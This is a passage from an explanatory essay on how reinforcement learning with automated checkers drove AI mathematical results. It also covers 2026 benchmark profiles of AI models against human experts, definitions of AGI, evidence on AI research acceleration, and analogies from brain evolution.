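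On some of these problems the best people were close behind. Quanta Magazine's *As AI Closed In on ‘Unique Games’ Proof* (2026) describes three computer scientists who rushed to publish a milestone result after hearing rumours of the AI proof. Alessandro Maria Masullo had an unfinished 900-page proof of the Riemann hypothesis, written without AI. AI therefore seems to have passed the human frontier in mathematics in steps, as chess engines did, but within months instead of years.

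### How a checker trains a model

Researchers call the method reinforcement learning with verifiable rewards. It starts from a pretrained model, known as the base model, and repeats four steps.

1. The model reads a problem and writes several separate solutions, often 8 or 16.
2. A program scores each solution. It may compare the final answer with a known one, run computer code against tests, or pass a proof to Lean. Success earns 1 and failure 0.
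3. The training program compares each solution with the rest of its group.
4. It adjusts the model so that better-than-average solutions become more likely and worse-than-average ones less likely.

A common version of the third step uses the formula

advantage = (score − average score) / standard deviation of the scores

If two of eight solutions are right, the average is 0.25 and the standard deviation is 0.43. Each right solution gets an advantage of about +1.73, and each wrong one gets about −0.58.

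DeepSeek-R1-Zero, which the Chinese company DeepSeek described in January 2025, is the best-known case of reinforcement learning applied directly to a base model. Developers had usually shown the base model worked examples first, but DeepSeek skipped that stage and rewarded the model only for correct answers and for following the required format. On the 2024 AIME, an American contest whose answers are whole numbers from 0 to 999, the model's score rose from about 16 per cent to more than 70. Its solutions also grew longer, and it rechecked its own steps more often.

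AlphaProof, the Google DeepMind program behind most of the 2024 Olympiad score, checked its work with Lean instead of an answer key. Its network proposed proof steps, a search tried many combinations of them, and Lean showed what remained to be proved after each step. AlphaProof learned first from computer code and mathematical text, then from proofs that people had written in Lean. Next, it trained on about 80 million formal statements that a language model had produced by translating about a million problems. Mistranslated statements were still useful because AlphaProof could try to prove or disprove them as written. For the hardest Olympiad problems, it also generated variations and trained on those, so that it had easier versions to solve.

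Training with a checker can take a model past the limit of imitating people, because the checker rewards any method that works, however few people use it. Suppose a model solves a certain kind of problem once in 1,000 attempts and usually makes a common human error. More imitation would not improve that rate, and a majority vote among its attempts would pick the error. If each round of training with a checker doubles the odds of the correct method, the odds start at 1 to 999, reach about even after ten rounds, and reach about 1,000 to 1 after twenty.

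Such gains can also build on each other. If a solution needs two steps, and the model finds each one once in 1,000 attempts, it finds both about once in a million. Once practice on easier problems has made one step routine, the model finds the solution about once in 1,000 attempts.

An AI model that copied mathematicians' beliefs would have had little reason to try to disprove the unit distance conjecture. Paul Erdős asked how many pairs among a given number of points on a flat sheet can be exactly one unit apart, and conjectured that a slightly skewed square grid is close to the best arrangement. The Decoder's *The first AI proof worthy of math's top journal landed* reports that OpenAI's model found arrangements with about 1 per cent more pairs for every doubling of the number of points, a gain that the conjecture ruled out. The mathematician Thomas Bloom wrote that a person could have found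 this only by betting against Erdős's opinion and trying to disprove it.

An answer key exists only for problems that somebody has solved, but Lean can check a proof of something nobody knew. Its checks are just as reliable when the system writing the proofs is better than every expert. In diagnosing eye disease, by contrast, the doctors who supplied the labels became a less reliable standard for judging the network as its accuracy approached theirs.

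### Does the training add abilities or bring them out?

Yue, Chen and colleagues (2025), in *Does Reinforcement Learning Really Incentivize Reasoning Capacity in LLMs*, argued that this kind of training mostly makes a model more reliable at what it could already do. They let each model attempt every problem many times and counted a problem as solved if any attempt was right. For a model that solves a problem with probability *p* on each attempt,

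chance of solving it within *k* attempts = 1 − (1 − *p*)^*k*

A model that gets a problem right 1 per cent of the time will almost certainly fail on a single attempt, but it has a 92 per cent chance of solving the problem at least once in 256 attempts. Yue and colleagues treated success within about 256 attempts as the limit of what a model can solve. They then trained Qwen2.5-7B, a 7-billion-parameter model, on 2,000 competition problems and tested it on 821 others.

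| Training steps | Training problems, 1 attempt | Training problems, 256 attempts | New problems, 1 attempt | New problems, 256 attempts |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 (base model) | 9.9% | 67.2% | 10.2% | 69.1% |
| 150 | 26.1% | 66.3% | 25.1% | 68.3% |
| 300 | 33.6% | 65.3% | 27.1% | 66.6% |
| 450 | 42.5% | 64.3% | 28.3% | 63.9% |

Success on the first attempt rose steeply, while success within 256 attempts fell slightly. In a similar test, a trained model solved 19 of 30 AIME problems, all of them among the 23 that its base model solved. The same pattern held for code and for problems that included pictures. The team also read the base model's right answers to the hardest arithmetic problems it had solved and found at least one valid solution for 24 of 25 problems, so lucky guesses do not explain its results.

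Yue and colleagues argue that a language model, unlike AlphaGo Zero, could hardly learn from random attempts because it has too many possible outputs. The base model makes learning possible by supplying sensible attempts, but it also keeps those attempts close to what it already does. The team found that a student model could go beyond its base by copying a stronger model's solutions. *When RLVR Shrinks the Reasoning Boundary* (2026) similarly argues that ordinary reinforcement learning of this kind mainly shifts probability among solutions the model already samples. *Reward Modeling for Reinforcement Learning-Based LLM Reasoning* (2026) adds a formal argument that these methods make no progress on a problem if the base model can't produce a right answer.

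### Problems on which every attempt fails

If all eight attempts at a problem fail, every score equals the average, so every advantage is zero and the model learns nothing from that problem. Cai, Fang and colleagues (2026) point out in *Curriculum Reinforcement Learning Can Incentivize Reasoning Capacity in LLMs* that these are exactly the problems the model would have to learn to solve to extend its abilities.

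They overcame this by using a teacher. In each of three rounds, they picked 20 problems near or just beyond the model's limit, gave the model worked solutions, and then returned to reinforcement learning. On average, this raised the success rate within 256 attempts to 9.8 percentage points above that of the base models, whereas ordinary training lowered it by 0.5 points. This supports Yue's diagnosis more than it contradicts it, because the new methods came from outside the model.

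The clearest counterexample comes from *RL Grokking Recipe* (Sun, Cao and colleagues, 2025), which invented a programming language based on a factory game so that no model could have seen it in pretraining. A model with 4 billion parameters failed every problem of one type, even with 128 attempts at each. Training that rewarded only complete solutions did not help. The team then gave partial credit for each test a program passed, which raised the success rate slightly above zero, and switched back to rewarding complete solutions. The model solved under 1 per cent of the problems for about 450 steps, then its success rate suddenly rose to nearly 100 per cent. People designed the partial credit, but nobody showed the model a solution. What it learned carried over to harder and combined problems, but only weakly to problems that needed an unconventional approach.

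*Does RLVR Extend Reasoning Boundaries?* (2025) gives a smaller example. Before training, a model that works from pictures and text solved no mazes with two turns in up to 512 attempts, and after training it solved about 10 per cent of them.

Chen, Zheng and colleagues (2026), in *Understanding Diversity Collapse in RLVR via the Lens of Overtraining*, dispute what a fall in the 256-attempt score means, attributing it to overtraining. A model that gets a problem right once in eight attempts is almost certain to solve it within 256, so further training on that problem cannot add to the problems it can solve. The extra training can reduce that number by making the model repeat the approaches it already uses most. Between the fifth and twentieth pass through the training problems, the model's success on one attempt rose only from 37.3 to 37.7 per cent, while its success within 256 attempts fell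 from 75.2 to 70.6 per cent.

Chen and colleagues also found that during training the model began to solve some problems that the base model had missed in all 256 attempts, but stopped solving a larger number of others. When they concentrated training on problems the model had not yet solved, its 256-attempt score on the 2025 AIME rose from 53.3 to 63.3 per cent. This is modest evidence, since the gain is three problems out of 30 on a model of 7 billion parameters. *The Debate on RLVR Reasoning Capability Boundary* (2025) offers a compromise, in which early training may narrow the range of problems a model can solve and prolonged training can widen it.

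A model can also look for problems of the right difficulty by itself. *Absolute Zero* (2025), by Zhao and colleagues, a team that overlaps with Yue's, describes a pretrained model that writes short programs and makes three kinds of puzzle from them: predict a program's output, find an input that would produce a given output, or write a program that fits some examples. Running the program supplies the right answer. The model gets a reward for solving puzzles and for setting ones that it sometimes solves but often fails. It gets no reward for setting puzzles it never solves.

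A version with 7 billion parameters improved by about 15 percentage points on a group of mathematics tests, although it had practised only on code. "Zero" refers to human-written exercises, since the model had already learned from human text, unlike Cowsik and colleagues' networks. The experiment shows that a model can improve without such exercises. It doesn't show how far that approach would go, because the model's scores stayed well below those of the leading models.

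### The cost of more training

Even if reinforcement learning can extend what a model can do, it might be too expensive. In *How Well Does Reinforcement Learning Scale?*, the philosopher Toby Ord compared putting more computation into reinforcement learning with letting the finished model think for longer each time someone uses it.

Ord read the rates off charts that OpenAI had published for its models o1 and o3. When o1 used 100 times more computation to answer, its AIME score rose from about 20 to 80 per cent, or 30 points for each tenfold increase. With 100 times more reinforcement learning, the score rose only from about 33 to 66. That is roughly half the rate, so the same gain from training needs twice as many tenfold increases:

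training increase needed = (increase in computation at use)²

Matching the gain from 100 times more computation when a model is used therefore takes about 10,000 times more training. A longer chart, from o1 to o3, fits this, showing a rise from about 26 to 88 per cent over a 10,000-fold increase in training.

These increases were cheap at first because reinforcement learning began as a tiny part of the total cost. If it costs 1 per cent as much as pretraining, a tenfold increase raises the total from 1.01 to 1.1 times the cost of pretraining. Once the two cost the same, a tenfold increase raises the total from 2 to 11 times. In November 2025, Ord expected perhaps one or two more jumps beyond GPT-5, which OpenAI had released that August, and then "the end of the line for cheap RL-scaling".

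A year later the forecast looks too pessimistic, at least for mathematics, where AI went from Olympiad gold to the Riemann hypothesis in 16 months. The estimate behind it may still be right. It comes from one company's models on one kind of test, and it describes the gains from more computation with a given method. Better methods can change how much computation those gains require, and developers rarely publish how much reinforcement learning they do.

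Ord also argued that most of the gains came from letting models think for longer, and the 2026 results fit that claim well. OpenAI's budget of up to $2,000 a problem pays for far more thinking than an ordinary question gets. Alpöge's work with Claude produced more than 250,000 pages. Bloom credited the unit distance result to "superhuman levels of patience" and knowledge of a vast range of techniques.

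### What the new proofs contain

The unit distance proof fits Yue's account. It uses tools that had been standard in algebraic number theory for decades, and the surprise was their use on a problem about points in a plane. According to a June 2026 Ars Technica article, reposted on SoylentNews, the model cleverly combined existing ideas but did not pioneer a new technique. A base model trained on the literature of both subjects might in principle produce the same combination, given enough attempts.

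In practice the number of attempts could be enormous, because the chance of an error grows with the length of a proof. If a proof takes 500 steps, a model that gets each one right 90 per cent of the time completes it about once in 10²³ attempts, and a model that gets each one right 99 per cent of the time about once in 150. Training that only makes a model more reliable at familiar steps can therefore make long proofs feasible for the first time. Yue's tests could not have shown this because they used contest problems with short solutions.

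The proof of the Unique Games Conjecture is harder to describe as a recombination. Proofs in this area usually depend on a code, a way of writing a value as a long string of bits so that a spot check of a few bits exposes errors. Dana Moshkovitz, a complexity theorist who had worked towards a proof for many years, read OpenAI's proof on the evening of its release. Aaronson, who is married to Moshkovitz, quotes her as saying that it "invents a completely new bizarre code". She would have expected the long code or the short code, and she compared the work to something by aliens.

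This was her first impression of a paper that she found almost impossible to read without AI help. It had irrelevant citations, and parts of it did not make sense to her. She still thinks a proof with a more natural code may exist. But she knows the earlier constructions as well as anyone, so her judgement is good evidence that the model was not limited to methods it had read about. It is weaker evidence against the abstraction barrier, because people had already defined the role that the new code fills.

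For the Riemann hypothesis, a person supplied part of the idea. According to Alpöge's account, quoted by thezvi in *Claude and Levent Alpöge Prove the Riemann Hypothesis*, Alpöge planned to combine two ideas that worked in a simplified setting, one of them already new, and found the right place to apply them. The argument builds on an older one by Stepanov, which settled a related problem but relied on a kind of repetition that is hard to find among the whole numbers. Claude proposed imitating it with a chain of transformations whose length grows with the square root of the range of numbers under study, a suggestion Alpöge expected to astonish other mathematicians.

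None of this separates what reinforcement learning added from what the base models could already do. OpenAI measured how often its models solved the unit distance problem with different amounts of thinking. The same measurement on the base model would show how much of that ability it had before reinforcement learning.

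## General models in 2026, above and below people at once

A general AI model does many kinds of work, so it would pass through a human-level stage only if its abilities came close to a person's on all of them at about the same time. Tests from the autumn of 2026 do not show this. Leading models carried out research calculations that take a specialist up to a day, while models from several companies could not count how many coffee mugs in a picture had no steam.

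### The profile in late 2026

In *TheoPhysEval*, Chandra, Mahajan and colleagues (2026) asked specialists in theoretical physics for the hardest problems in their fields. Each problem had to relate to current research and have an answer that was known, easy to check, hard to guess and absent from the literature. The 50 problems they received range from the flow of a fluid over a plate to black holes. A typical problem would take a world expert about a day or less, and experts in neighbouring fields considerably longer.

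The team gave the problems to AI agents, meaning language models that can use tools such as computer code. Each agent worked without hints, once with web access and once without.

| Agent | Solved with web access | Solved without |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-6 Astra (OpenAI) | 49 of 50 | 46 |
| Claude Opus 5.5 (Anthropic) | 46 | 46 |
| Gemini 3.8 Flash (Google) | 34 | 31 |
| DeepSeek-V4.1-Flash | 27 | 25 |
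| GLM 5.3 | 21 | 26 |

Astra's 50 attempts with web access cost $116, or about $2.30 each. It failed only on a problem that no agent solved, which was to find an equation that produces a given curve. The team first marked several more of its answers wrong, but the experts then found that the errors were in their own solutions. Doctors' labels had become a similar weak point in diagnosing eye disease once systems performed nearly as well as the doctors, but physicists can redo a calculation and correct the answer key.

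The human range on this test is hard to locate. Chandra and colleagues doubt that any physicist has the expertise to attempt more than a fraction of the problems. DeepSeek's model solved about half, so it probably did better on the whole collection than any single physicist could. But a specialist would beat it on many of the individual problems, and a panel of 50 physicists would outscore it overall. Some of the weaker agents' mistakes would have been obvious to an expert, such as applying formulas for five dimensions to a problem set in four.

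The test covers only a late stage of research, since somebody had already chosen the problems. Most of them apply known techniques to a new case. In the experience of Chandra and colleagues, current agents are poor at switching to a simpler but equally interesting problem when the original proves too hard. When asked for new problems, the agents dwell on details that people find dull. The team did not measure these impressions.

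The Remote Labor Index is closer to ordinary work. It tests agents on freelance projects that clients paid for, and measures how often the result is at least as good as a human professional's. The best agent scored 2.5 per cent when Mazeika and colleagues introduced the index in October 2025. In November 2026 Anthropic reported 41.3 per cent for its model Claude Fable 5.2, and about 21 per cent for Astra, which had solved nearly all the physics problems.

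A typical professional would score somewhere above 50 per cent on this index, because two equally good professionals would each match or beat the other at least half the time. By that standard, Fable was not far below human level, after a rise of nearly 39 points in 13 months.

Whether models outperform people depends on the size of the job as well as its kind. METR, a nonprofit organisation in Berkeley that evaluates AI models, compared people and agents on a public contest to train a small language model as fast as possible. According to The Decoder's *METR introduces a new metric*, people spent about $2,500 on each one per cent gain in speed. METR let six models spend up to $10,000 per run. The best gained about 1.5 per cent, while people would have gained about 4 per cent for the same money. On smaller budgets, some agents were better value than people, the best of them up to $3,300.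 These models date from before the autumn, and newer ones may do better.

At the other end of the profile, *Humanity's First Exam* (Kelly, Kementsietsidis and colleagues, 2026) tested 18 models on 544 questions that most people find easy, in groups of four close variants. One question asks for the colour of the third letter of each word in a neon sign. A starting question qualified only if it tested a single skill, it needed no special knowledge, and at least one of five earlier models had failed it at least once in four tries.

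The five best models answered 96 to 98 per cent of the questions correctly on a single try. Their average fell to 86 per cent when they had to be right on every repeated try and variant. A model that is right 97 per cent of the time and makes mistakes at random gives four right answers in a row about 89 per cent of the time, and sixteen in a row about 61 per cent. A person's score would also fall under this rule, because people make mistakes when they answer many questions in a row. About 73 per cent of the models' wrong answers were on visual perception questions, where extra reasoning helped much less than it did with text.

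*HumanSightBench* (2026) shows a larger gap. It has 2,876 questions about images, all of which people can solve, and the strongest of eight models scored 65.6 per cent on a measure based on three attempts.

The way researchers chose their questions sharpens the contrast between physics and vision. Kelly and colleagues looked for easy questions that a model had already got wrong. Chandra and colleagues needed answers that a computer could check, and developers have trained models heavily on problems of that kind. A random sample of human work would probably give less extreme results than either test. But the gap between Astra's 98 per cent in physics and its 21 per cent on freelance projects is too wide to come only from the choice of questions.

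### Human level depends on the summary

Suppose a system's output on five tasks, divided by a median professional's, gives ratios of 0.2, 0.5, 0.9, 2 and 10. The mean is 2.72, so by that measure the system is far above human level. The median is 0.9, just below human level, and the minimum is 0.2. The geometric mean, the fifth root of the product of the ratios, is 1.12.

If every ratio doubles each year, each summary gives its own date for human level.

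| Summary | Value now | When it passes 1 |
|---|---|---|
| Mean | 2.72 | 1.4 years ago |
| Geometric mean | 1.12 | About 2 months ago |
| Median | 0.9 | In about 2 months |
| Minimum | 0.2 | In 2.3 years |

The dates span almost four years, even though the system improves smoothly. When the ratio for its worst task reaches 1, the other four are 2.5, 4.5, 10 and 50. The system is never close to a professional on all five tasks at once.

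A single extreme ratio can also distort the mean. If the best ratio were 1,000 instead of 10, as it might be for arithmetic, the mean would be about 200, but the median would still be 0.9.

Which summary matters depends on how the tasks fit together. Suppose a job has five parts that each take a professional one day, and the ratios are speeds. Working alone, the system needs 5, 2, 1.1, 0.5 and 0.1 days, or 8.7 in all, so it is slower than the professional, who needs five days, even though its average ratio is 2.72. If the professional does the first three parts and the system does the last two, the job takes 3.6 days. A system with a low minimum ratio can therefore change how people work before it can replace them.

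### Definitions of AGI and superintelligence

Definitions of AGI differ partly because they summarise the profile differently. Genewein and colleagues use a median-human standard, which is close to requiring a median ratio of at least 1. The example system just misses it. OpenAI's charter defines AGI as systems that outperform people at most economically valuable work, so the example system would qualify if its two best tasks made up most of the value. Demis Hassabis, the head of Google DeepMind, defines it as a system that can do pretty much any cognitive task people can, so whether a system qualifies depends on its weakest task.

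Genewein and colleagues count a system as artificial superintelligence only if it can outperform tens of thousands of well-coordinated experts who spend ten years on one problem, and finish perhaps ten times sooner. It must do so in virtually all fields of human activity, so AlphaFold, which is superhuman in only one, does not qualify. The experts may use only the technology of 2010, because otherwise they could build a superintelligence and let it solve the problem. A system at expert level on everything would fall between AGI and superintelligence.

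On these definitions, AGI is almost automatically a waypoint. Any system that beats large groups of experts at virtually everything also matches the median person at most things, so if its skills improve gradually, it meets the lower standard first, though it need not resemble a person when it does.

Goldfeder, Wyder and colleagues (2026), in *AI Must Embrace Specialization via Superhuman Adaptable Intelligence*, object to treating people as the model of general intelligence. They argue that evolution specialised people for surviving in the physical world. Walking seems easier to us than chess, but for computers chess is easier. Magnus Carlsen is good at chess only compared with other people, since it is not particularly hard to write a program that beats him.

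Hassabis and Elon Musk have replied that the human brain is general in the sense that a computer is, because with enough time, memory and data it could learn anything computable. Goldfeder and colleagues answer that real people have limited memory, time and attention, and so can handle only a tiny share of possible problems. The two sides disagree partly because one describes what a brain could do in principle and the other what it does in a lifetime. What it does in a lifetime matters more for comparisons with machines, because tests measure what people actually do.

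If human ability is one specialised profile among many, there is no particular reason to expect a machine trained in a quite different way to pass through that profile. This part of the argument fits the evidence from 2026 well.

Their further claim that specialised systems will outperform general ones has less support. It relies on the "No Free Lunch" theorem, under which no single learning method is best on every problem. The theorem weights all possible problems equally, including those with no pattern to learn, so it is weak evidence about the problems people care about. The agents that did so well in physics were general models running in ordinary commercial software.

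*Taboo “human-level intelligence”* recommends dropping the term. An AI could be dangerous without being a great composer or art historian, and if the term meant being the best at everything, no human would have human-level intelligence. One commenter still finds the term useful in hypothetical discussions. But the commenter suggests that broadly human-level systems may never exist, because a system could remain obviously worse than people in some respects until it is superintelligent.

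For many decisions, it is more useful to ask whether a system has a particular ability, such as breaking into a power company's network or speeding up AI research. A system may gain such an ability with a different mix of skills from a person's, as chess engines gained their strength by calculating more moves.

### Advantages that grow with computing power

Genewein and colleagues list several advantages of digital systems that help explain why a system that matches people on the quality of its work is often far ahead on other measures:

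- **Speed.** Current models can take in several books in seconds, and more computing power lets them think faster or pursue many lines of thought in parallel.
- **Memory.** They can hold far more in working memory than people can and have memorised large parts of the internet.
- **Copying.** A developer can duplicate a system together with everything it has learned, pause it, restore it or move it to a better computer.
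- **Shared learning.** Copies can exchange recorded experience and, if they are alike, even the adjustments that training makes to their parameters.

A human expert passes on skill slowly, through teaching, but copies of an AI system can pool what they learn. If 1,000 copies each practise a different task for an hour and pool the results, every copy can benefit from 1,000 hours of practice.

Costs also fall quickly. Genewein and colleagues reached their figure of tenfold annual growth in effective computing power by multiplying three yearly trends and rounding down from 11.25. Hardware performance per dollar improves 1.5 times, spending grows 2.5 times, and algorithms become three times more efficient. Even without growth in spending, they expect the computing cost of a fixed task to fall at least fourfold a year. At that rate, a task that costs a billion dollars today would cost about $244,000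 in six years.

At that rate, a system that did a $100,000-a-year job for $10 billion a year would take a little over eight years to match the person's salary. It would reach human-level quality that much earlier than human-level cost. But more capable systems might need much more computing, which would slow the fall in the price of the best work.

People keep some advantages. Brains may be more energy-efficient, because analogue computation can in principle use less energy than digital computation. Neil Lawrence, cited by Genewein and colleagues, argues that people develop deep models of the world because they can take in and share information only slowly. A machine without that limit might not need such models, and so might never form them.

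### Did progress slow as models neared people?

If systems became harder to improve near human level, progress should have slowed as models caught up with experts on one test after another. One measure of progress is the length of the programming tasks a model can complete, measured by the time they take a human. Understanding AI gives METR's estimates as 4 minutes for GPT-4 in March 2023, 3 hours for GPT-5 in August 2025 and 12 hours for Claude Opus 4.6 in February 2026. Task length doubled about every five months between the first two models and about every three months between the last two. A comparison of only three models is rough, but it shows no slowdown.

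METR also examined Anthropic's internal data and interviewed its staff from mid-August to late October 2026. It estimated that Anthropic's models were improving on well-specified tasks about twice as fast as they had between March 2024 and October 2025. Infobae's *Anthropic no ha puesto freno a la IA* (2026) gives the plausible range as 1.3 to 3 times. On an index that combines many benchmarks, the pace was 1.9 times the earlier one, with a 95 per cent confidence interval of 1.5 to 2.8.

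METR was confident that faster growth in training compute had not caused the acceleration. It estimated, with uncertainty, that the use of AI in research accounted for about 80 per cent of it, with people still directing the work. The Indian Express' *How is Anthropic using AI to speed up its own development?* reports that employees using the strongest internal model rated themselves about 12 times as productive on average. METR treated these ratings as very weak evidence, but they need not contradict the estimate for the whole company. If AI made 55 per cent of the work 12 times faster and left the rest unchanged, the work overall would go about twice as fast.

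These figures count against the view that models level off near human performance, but they measure progress per year, not per unit of research effort. If AI tripled effective research effort while each gain took 1.5 times as much effort to find, progress would still run at twice the old rate. So the systems might be getting harder to improve even if the yearly figures don't show it. Infobae reports that METR saw no important obstacle to further progress over the next 12 months but was not confident in that conclusion.

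The index also measures tasks whose results are easy to check, so it may exaggerate improvement. Progress tends to slow near human level on tasks where people supply the answers, and such an index is least likely to include those tasks. Epoch AI's *Have AI capabilities accelerated* finds a clear acceleration in several measures since reasoning models appeared in 2024, and gives a similar warning about work that is harder to verify. METR's evidence is therefore strong against a general barrier at human level, but weak on whether progress slows in tasks like judging an essay or managing a team.

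The choice of starting point may also exaggerate the acceleration, because growth between 2023 and 2025 may have been unusually slow. The acceleration depends partly on models that Anthropic has not released. As thezvi points out in *AI R&D Is Accelerating Towards Potential RSI in 2027*, someone looking only at public models could argue that the rate was unchanged apart from a single jump, which would still not be a slowdown.

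Outsiders cannot check much of this. METR's *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026) states that Anthropic redacted most of the evidence METR had found most informative, and that much of it had several plausible interpretations. Anthropic co-founder Sam McCandlish defended the redactions in a post quoted by KSL's *Anthropic rapidly accelerating AI development amid slowdown calls, research group says*, saying that the details could show other developers how to go faster. The estimate also covers only one company.

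Naam argues in *The Most Important Charts in AI are Wrong* that data from two other companies, OpenAI and Google, show agents handling much shorter tasks in real work than benchmark trends predict. At OpenAI, the length of task that agents completed with 80 per cent success grew far more slowly between June and October 2026 than those trends implied. Real projects have unclear goals and messy surroundings that benchmarks leave out. Naam's data show slower growth on such work, but no halt at the level of a human employee.

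Tests are also running out of room to show further progress. Kinniment, Shetty and colleagues (2026) report in *AI R&D-relevant model capabilities are improving rapidly* that the abilities of public models that matter for AI research are getting harder to measure. For *How Good Are Frontier Models at Physics?*, Ansari, Sun and colleagues (2026) had experts regrade leading physics benchmarks and found faulty evaluations and scores close to the maximum. Astra could improve on its result in *TheoPhysEval* by only one problem, so a much stronger successor would score almost the same, and a chart of the scores would appear to show a plateau at expert level.

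## Analogies from evolution, animals, children and flight

A test on which leading models already score close to the maximum can't show how far AI will go beyond people, or how soon. Writers therefore also reason from cases outside AI, mainly how evolution produced humans, what other animals can do, how children learn and how people learned to fly. They use these cases to argue that something is possible, that one ability has to come before another, that progress will be fast or slow, or that there is a limit. A case can be good evidence for one of these claims and no evidence for the others. For example, birds showed that something heavier than air can fly, but nobody could have used them to predict when people would fly.

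### From the mouse to Einstein

In *My Childhood Role Model* (2008), Yudkowsky argues that people imagine a scale of intelligence running from a "village idiot" to Einstein because they deal only with each other in everyday life. He instead places a mouse, a chimpanzee, the village idiot and Einstein all near the low end of the scale, with the village idiot almost touching Einstein. Einstein's brain had the same parts as everyone else's, with perhaps some minor genetic differences, while a chimpanzee's brain differs from a person's far more.

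The blogger Scott Alexander describes what this might mean for AI in his Slate Star Codex post *Where The Falling Einstein Meets The Rising Mouse*. If AI reached the level of a mouse in 2020 and a chimpanzee in 2030, it might match an average person on 1 January 2040 and Einstein the next day. The argument is about speed, and it assumes that engineers can quickly close the gap between two levels of intelligence if the brains at those levels are alike.

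Counts of brain cells support the claim that human brains are alike. A mouse has about 70 million neurons, a chimpanzee about 28 billion and a person about 86 billion. It takes between eight and nine doublings to get from mouse to chimpanzee, and fewer than two from chimpanzee to person. Alexander cites a sample of 46 men whose brains ranged from 1,050 to 1,500 cubic centimetres, only half a doubling.

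People's abilities vary much more. When the cognitive scientist Douglas Hofstadter saw Yudkowsky's diagram in 2006, he objected that Einstein belonged far off to the right. AI Impacts' *The range of human intelligence* gives some evidence for his view. In a 1957 study of laboratories, the most productive researchers often produced at least ten times as much as the least productive. In one Putnam competition, a mathematics contest for university students, a third of the entrants scored zero and one scored 100. AI Impacts grants that such gaps may come partly from learning or from skills that have little to do with general intelligence.

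Grace (2015), in *Making or breaking a thinking machine*, uses an analogy to explain how similar brains can perform so differently. In a yard full of rocket cars that look the same, some go hundreds of miles an hour and others barely crawl. A slow rocket car with a broken fuel tank can be repaired in an afternoon, because it already contains nearly all the design work for a fast one. A car built from scratch contains none of that work, so matching the slowest rocket car doesn't mean it will soon match the fastest.

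Grace thinks many differences between people could be of this kind. Harmful mutations appear in every generation and natural selection removes them only gradually, so intelligence would vary between people no matter how hard it was to design a better brain. The variation is therefore little evidence of how long engineers would need to get from an average mind to an excellent one. As an extreme case, a dead person's brain closely resembles a living one, but AI that could do no more than a dead person was not about to surpass living people.

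This is the strongest reply to Yudkowsky's analogy, but it is about how long it takes to design new systems, not how long it takes to train them. A half-trained network is much like the rocket car with the broken tank, because its design is already good and it only needs more training. AlphaGo Zero went from random play to playing better than Lee Sedol in a day and a half, although people had taken decades to find its design. One of Grace's readers asked whether computers might quickly become better instances of an existing design. Grace answered that the best AI is by definition the best anyone has designed, and that it would be strange if researchers had a good design and only broken copies of it. That was a reasonable answer in 2015, but since then developers have often improved a design mainly by training it longer or making it larger.

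Grace also gave a reason, in the 2015 essay on the slow crossing of the human range, why general AI might cross that range faster than chess programs did. The standard deviation of human brain size is about 10 per cent, so on a logarithmic scale a doubling is about seven standard deviations:

ln 2 / ln 1.1 ≈ 7.3

Brain size has a correlation of roughly one-third with intelligence. Multiplying this by the number of standard deviations in a doubling of brain size gives a gain of about two standard deviations of intelligence per doubling. Grace put this gain at very roughly 300 Elo points in chess, compared with 30 to 60 points for doubling a chess engine's hardware.

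At 300 points per doubling, the 2,082 points from beginner to the best human player would take about seven doublings, and at 30 to 60 points they would take between 35 and 69. If effective computing power grows tenfold a year, as Genewein and colleagues estimate, seven doublings take about two years and 35 to 69 doublings take between 10 and 21. The 300-point figure is uncertain because it comes from comparing people whose brains differ in size by a few per cent and extrapolating to a brain twice the size. People with larger brains may also have had better food or health as children. Grace called each of the correlations problematic.

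Yudkowsky and Hofstadter place every mind on a single line. *Artificial Intelligence as Strange Intelligence* (2026) rejects this for AI because strange errors don't rule out outstanding general intelligence and a high IQ score doesn't prove broad ability. AGI Friday's *Does It Matter That Intelligence Isn't One-Dimensional?* calls the objection a quibble, like refusing to call a machine larger than a person because "largeness" has no exact definition. The comparison with size works well for extremes, since a whale is larger than a dog by any measure, but whether a python is larger than a dog depends on whether one measures length or weight. A single line may therefore be good enough for a system far above people at everything, but it fails for systems near human level, which are the ones that matter for the waypoint question.

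### Why the human range might be wide

Alexander found both Yudkowsky's argument and Grace's chess data convincing, and tried to reconcile them. Grace's account of mutations did not satisfy him, because the gap between a mouse and an average person still seemed much larger than the gap between an average person and Einstein.

Alexander considers whether brains are bad at chess because they evolved for something else. The brain does complicated calculations when a person catches a ball, yet most people can't multiply two two-digit numbers in their heads. He compares this to a child whose parents have locked a $5,000 gaming computer so that it runs only Minecraft, a game about building with blocks. If she builds a calculator out of Minecraft blocks, it will do only a few sums a second, however fast the computer is. By this account, a weak chess player uses a tiny part of the brain's power and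 a master uses much more, so the range of human skill is wide. Alexander notes that this account fits driving badly, because the brain did evolve to see objects and steer around them. When he was writing, self-driving cars seemed to have stalled between the worst human drivers and the best.

He also considered uneven abilities. A self-driving car may have far better reflexes than any person but be far worse on ice, and the average of the two might happen to fall within the human range. He was surprised that this happened so often. A good explanation from one of his readers is that people compare themselves with machines only on tasks where both have a chance, which excludes tasks like compiling spreadsheets. Tasks on which machines went straight from useless to unbeatable are therefore rarely recorded, and this makes the human range look harder to cross than it is.

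Alexander himself preferred a different idea, that humans are so far beyond other animals that even small differences between people are large. He imagines a "Zoological IQ" on which mice score 10, chimpanzees 20, the village idiot 50, an average person 100 and Einstein 200. An AI project that gained four points a year would match a chimpanzee after five years. It would then need another 7.5 years to reach the bottom of the human range and 37.5 more to cross it.

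The scores are made up, and real measures don't settle the matter. Alexander tried the encephalisation quotient, which compares an animal's brain with the size expected for its body. Mice have 0.5, chimpanzees 2.5 and humans 7.5. The step from mouse to chimpanzee is larger as a ratio (five times against three), but the step from chimpanzee to human is larger as a difference (five units against two). The quotient is also a poor guide to ability, since capuchin monkeys have much higher quotients than gorillas but do worse on cognitive tests.

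If Alexander's idea is right, AI would take a long time to cross the human range at a steady pace, as chess programs did. But evolution would also have raised intelligence enormously in a short time, which suggests that intelligence is easy to increase once the basic design exists. He compares intelligence to the hydrogen bomb, which was very hard to invent but easy to make bigger by adding hydrogen.

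### A scaled-up primate brain

Work by the neuroscientist Suzana Herculano-Houzel gives the hydrogen bomb comparison some support. She and her colleagues liquefied brain tissue from more than 30 species and counted the cell nuclei in it. Her chapter in *In the Light of Evolution* (2013) explains that the number of neurons that fit into a brain of a given size depends on the kind of animal. In rodents, brain mass grows with the number of neurons to the power of about 1.5, so ten times as many neurons need a brain about 35 times as large. In primates, ten times as many neurons need a brain only 10 or 11 times as large.

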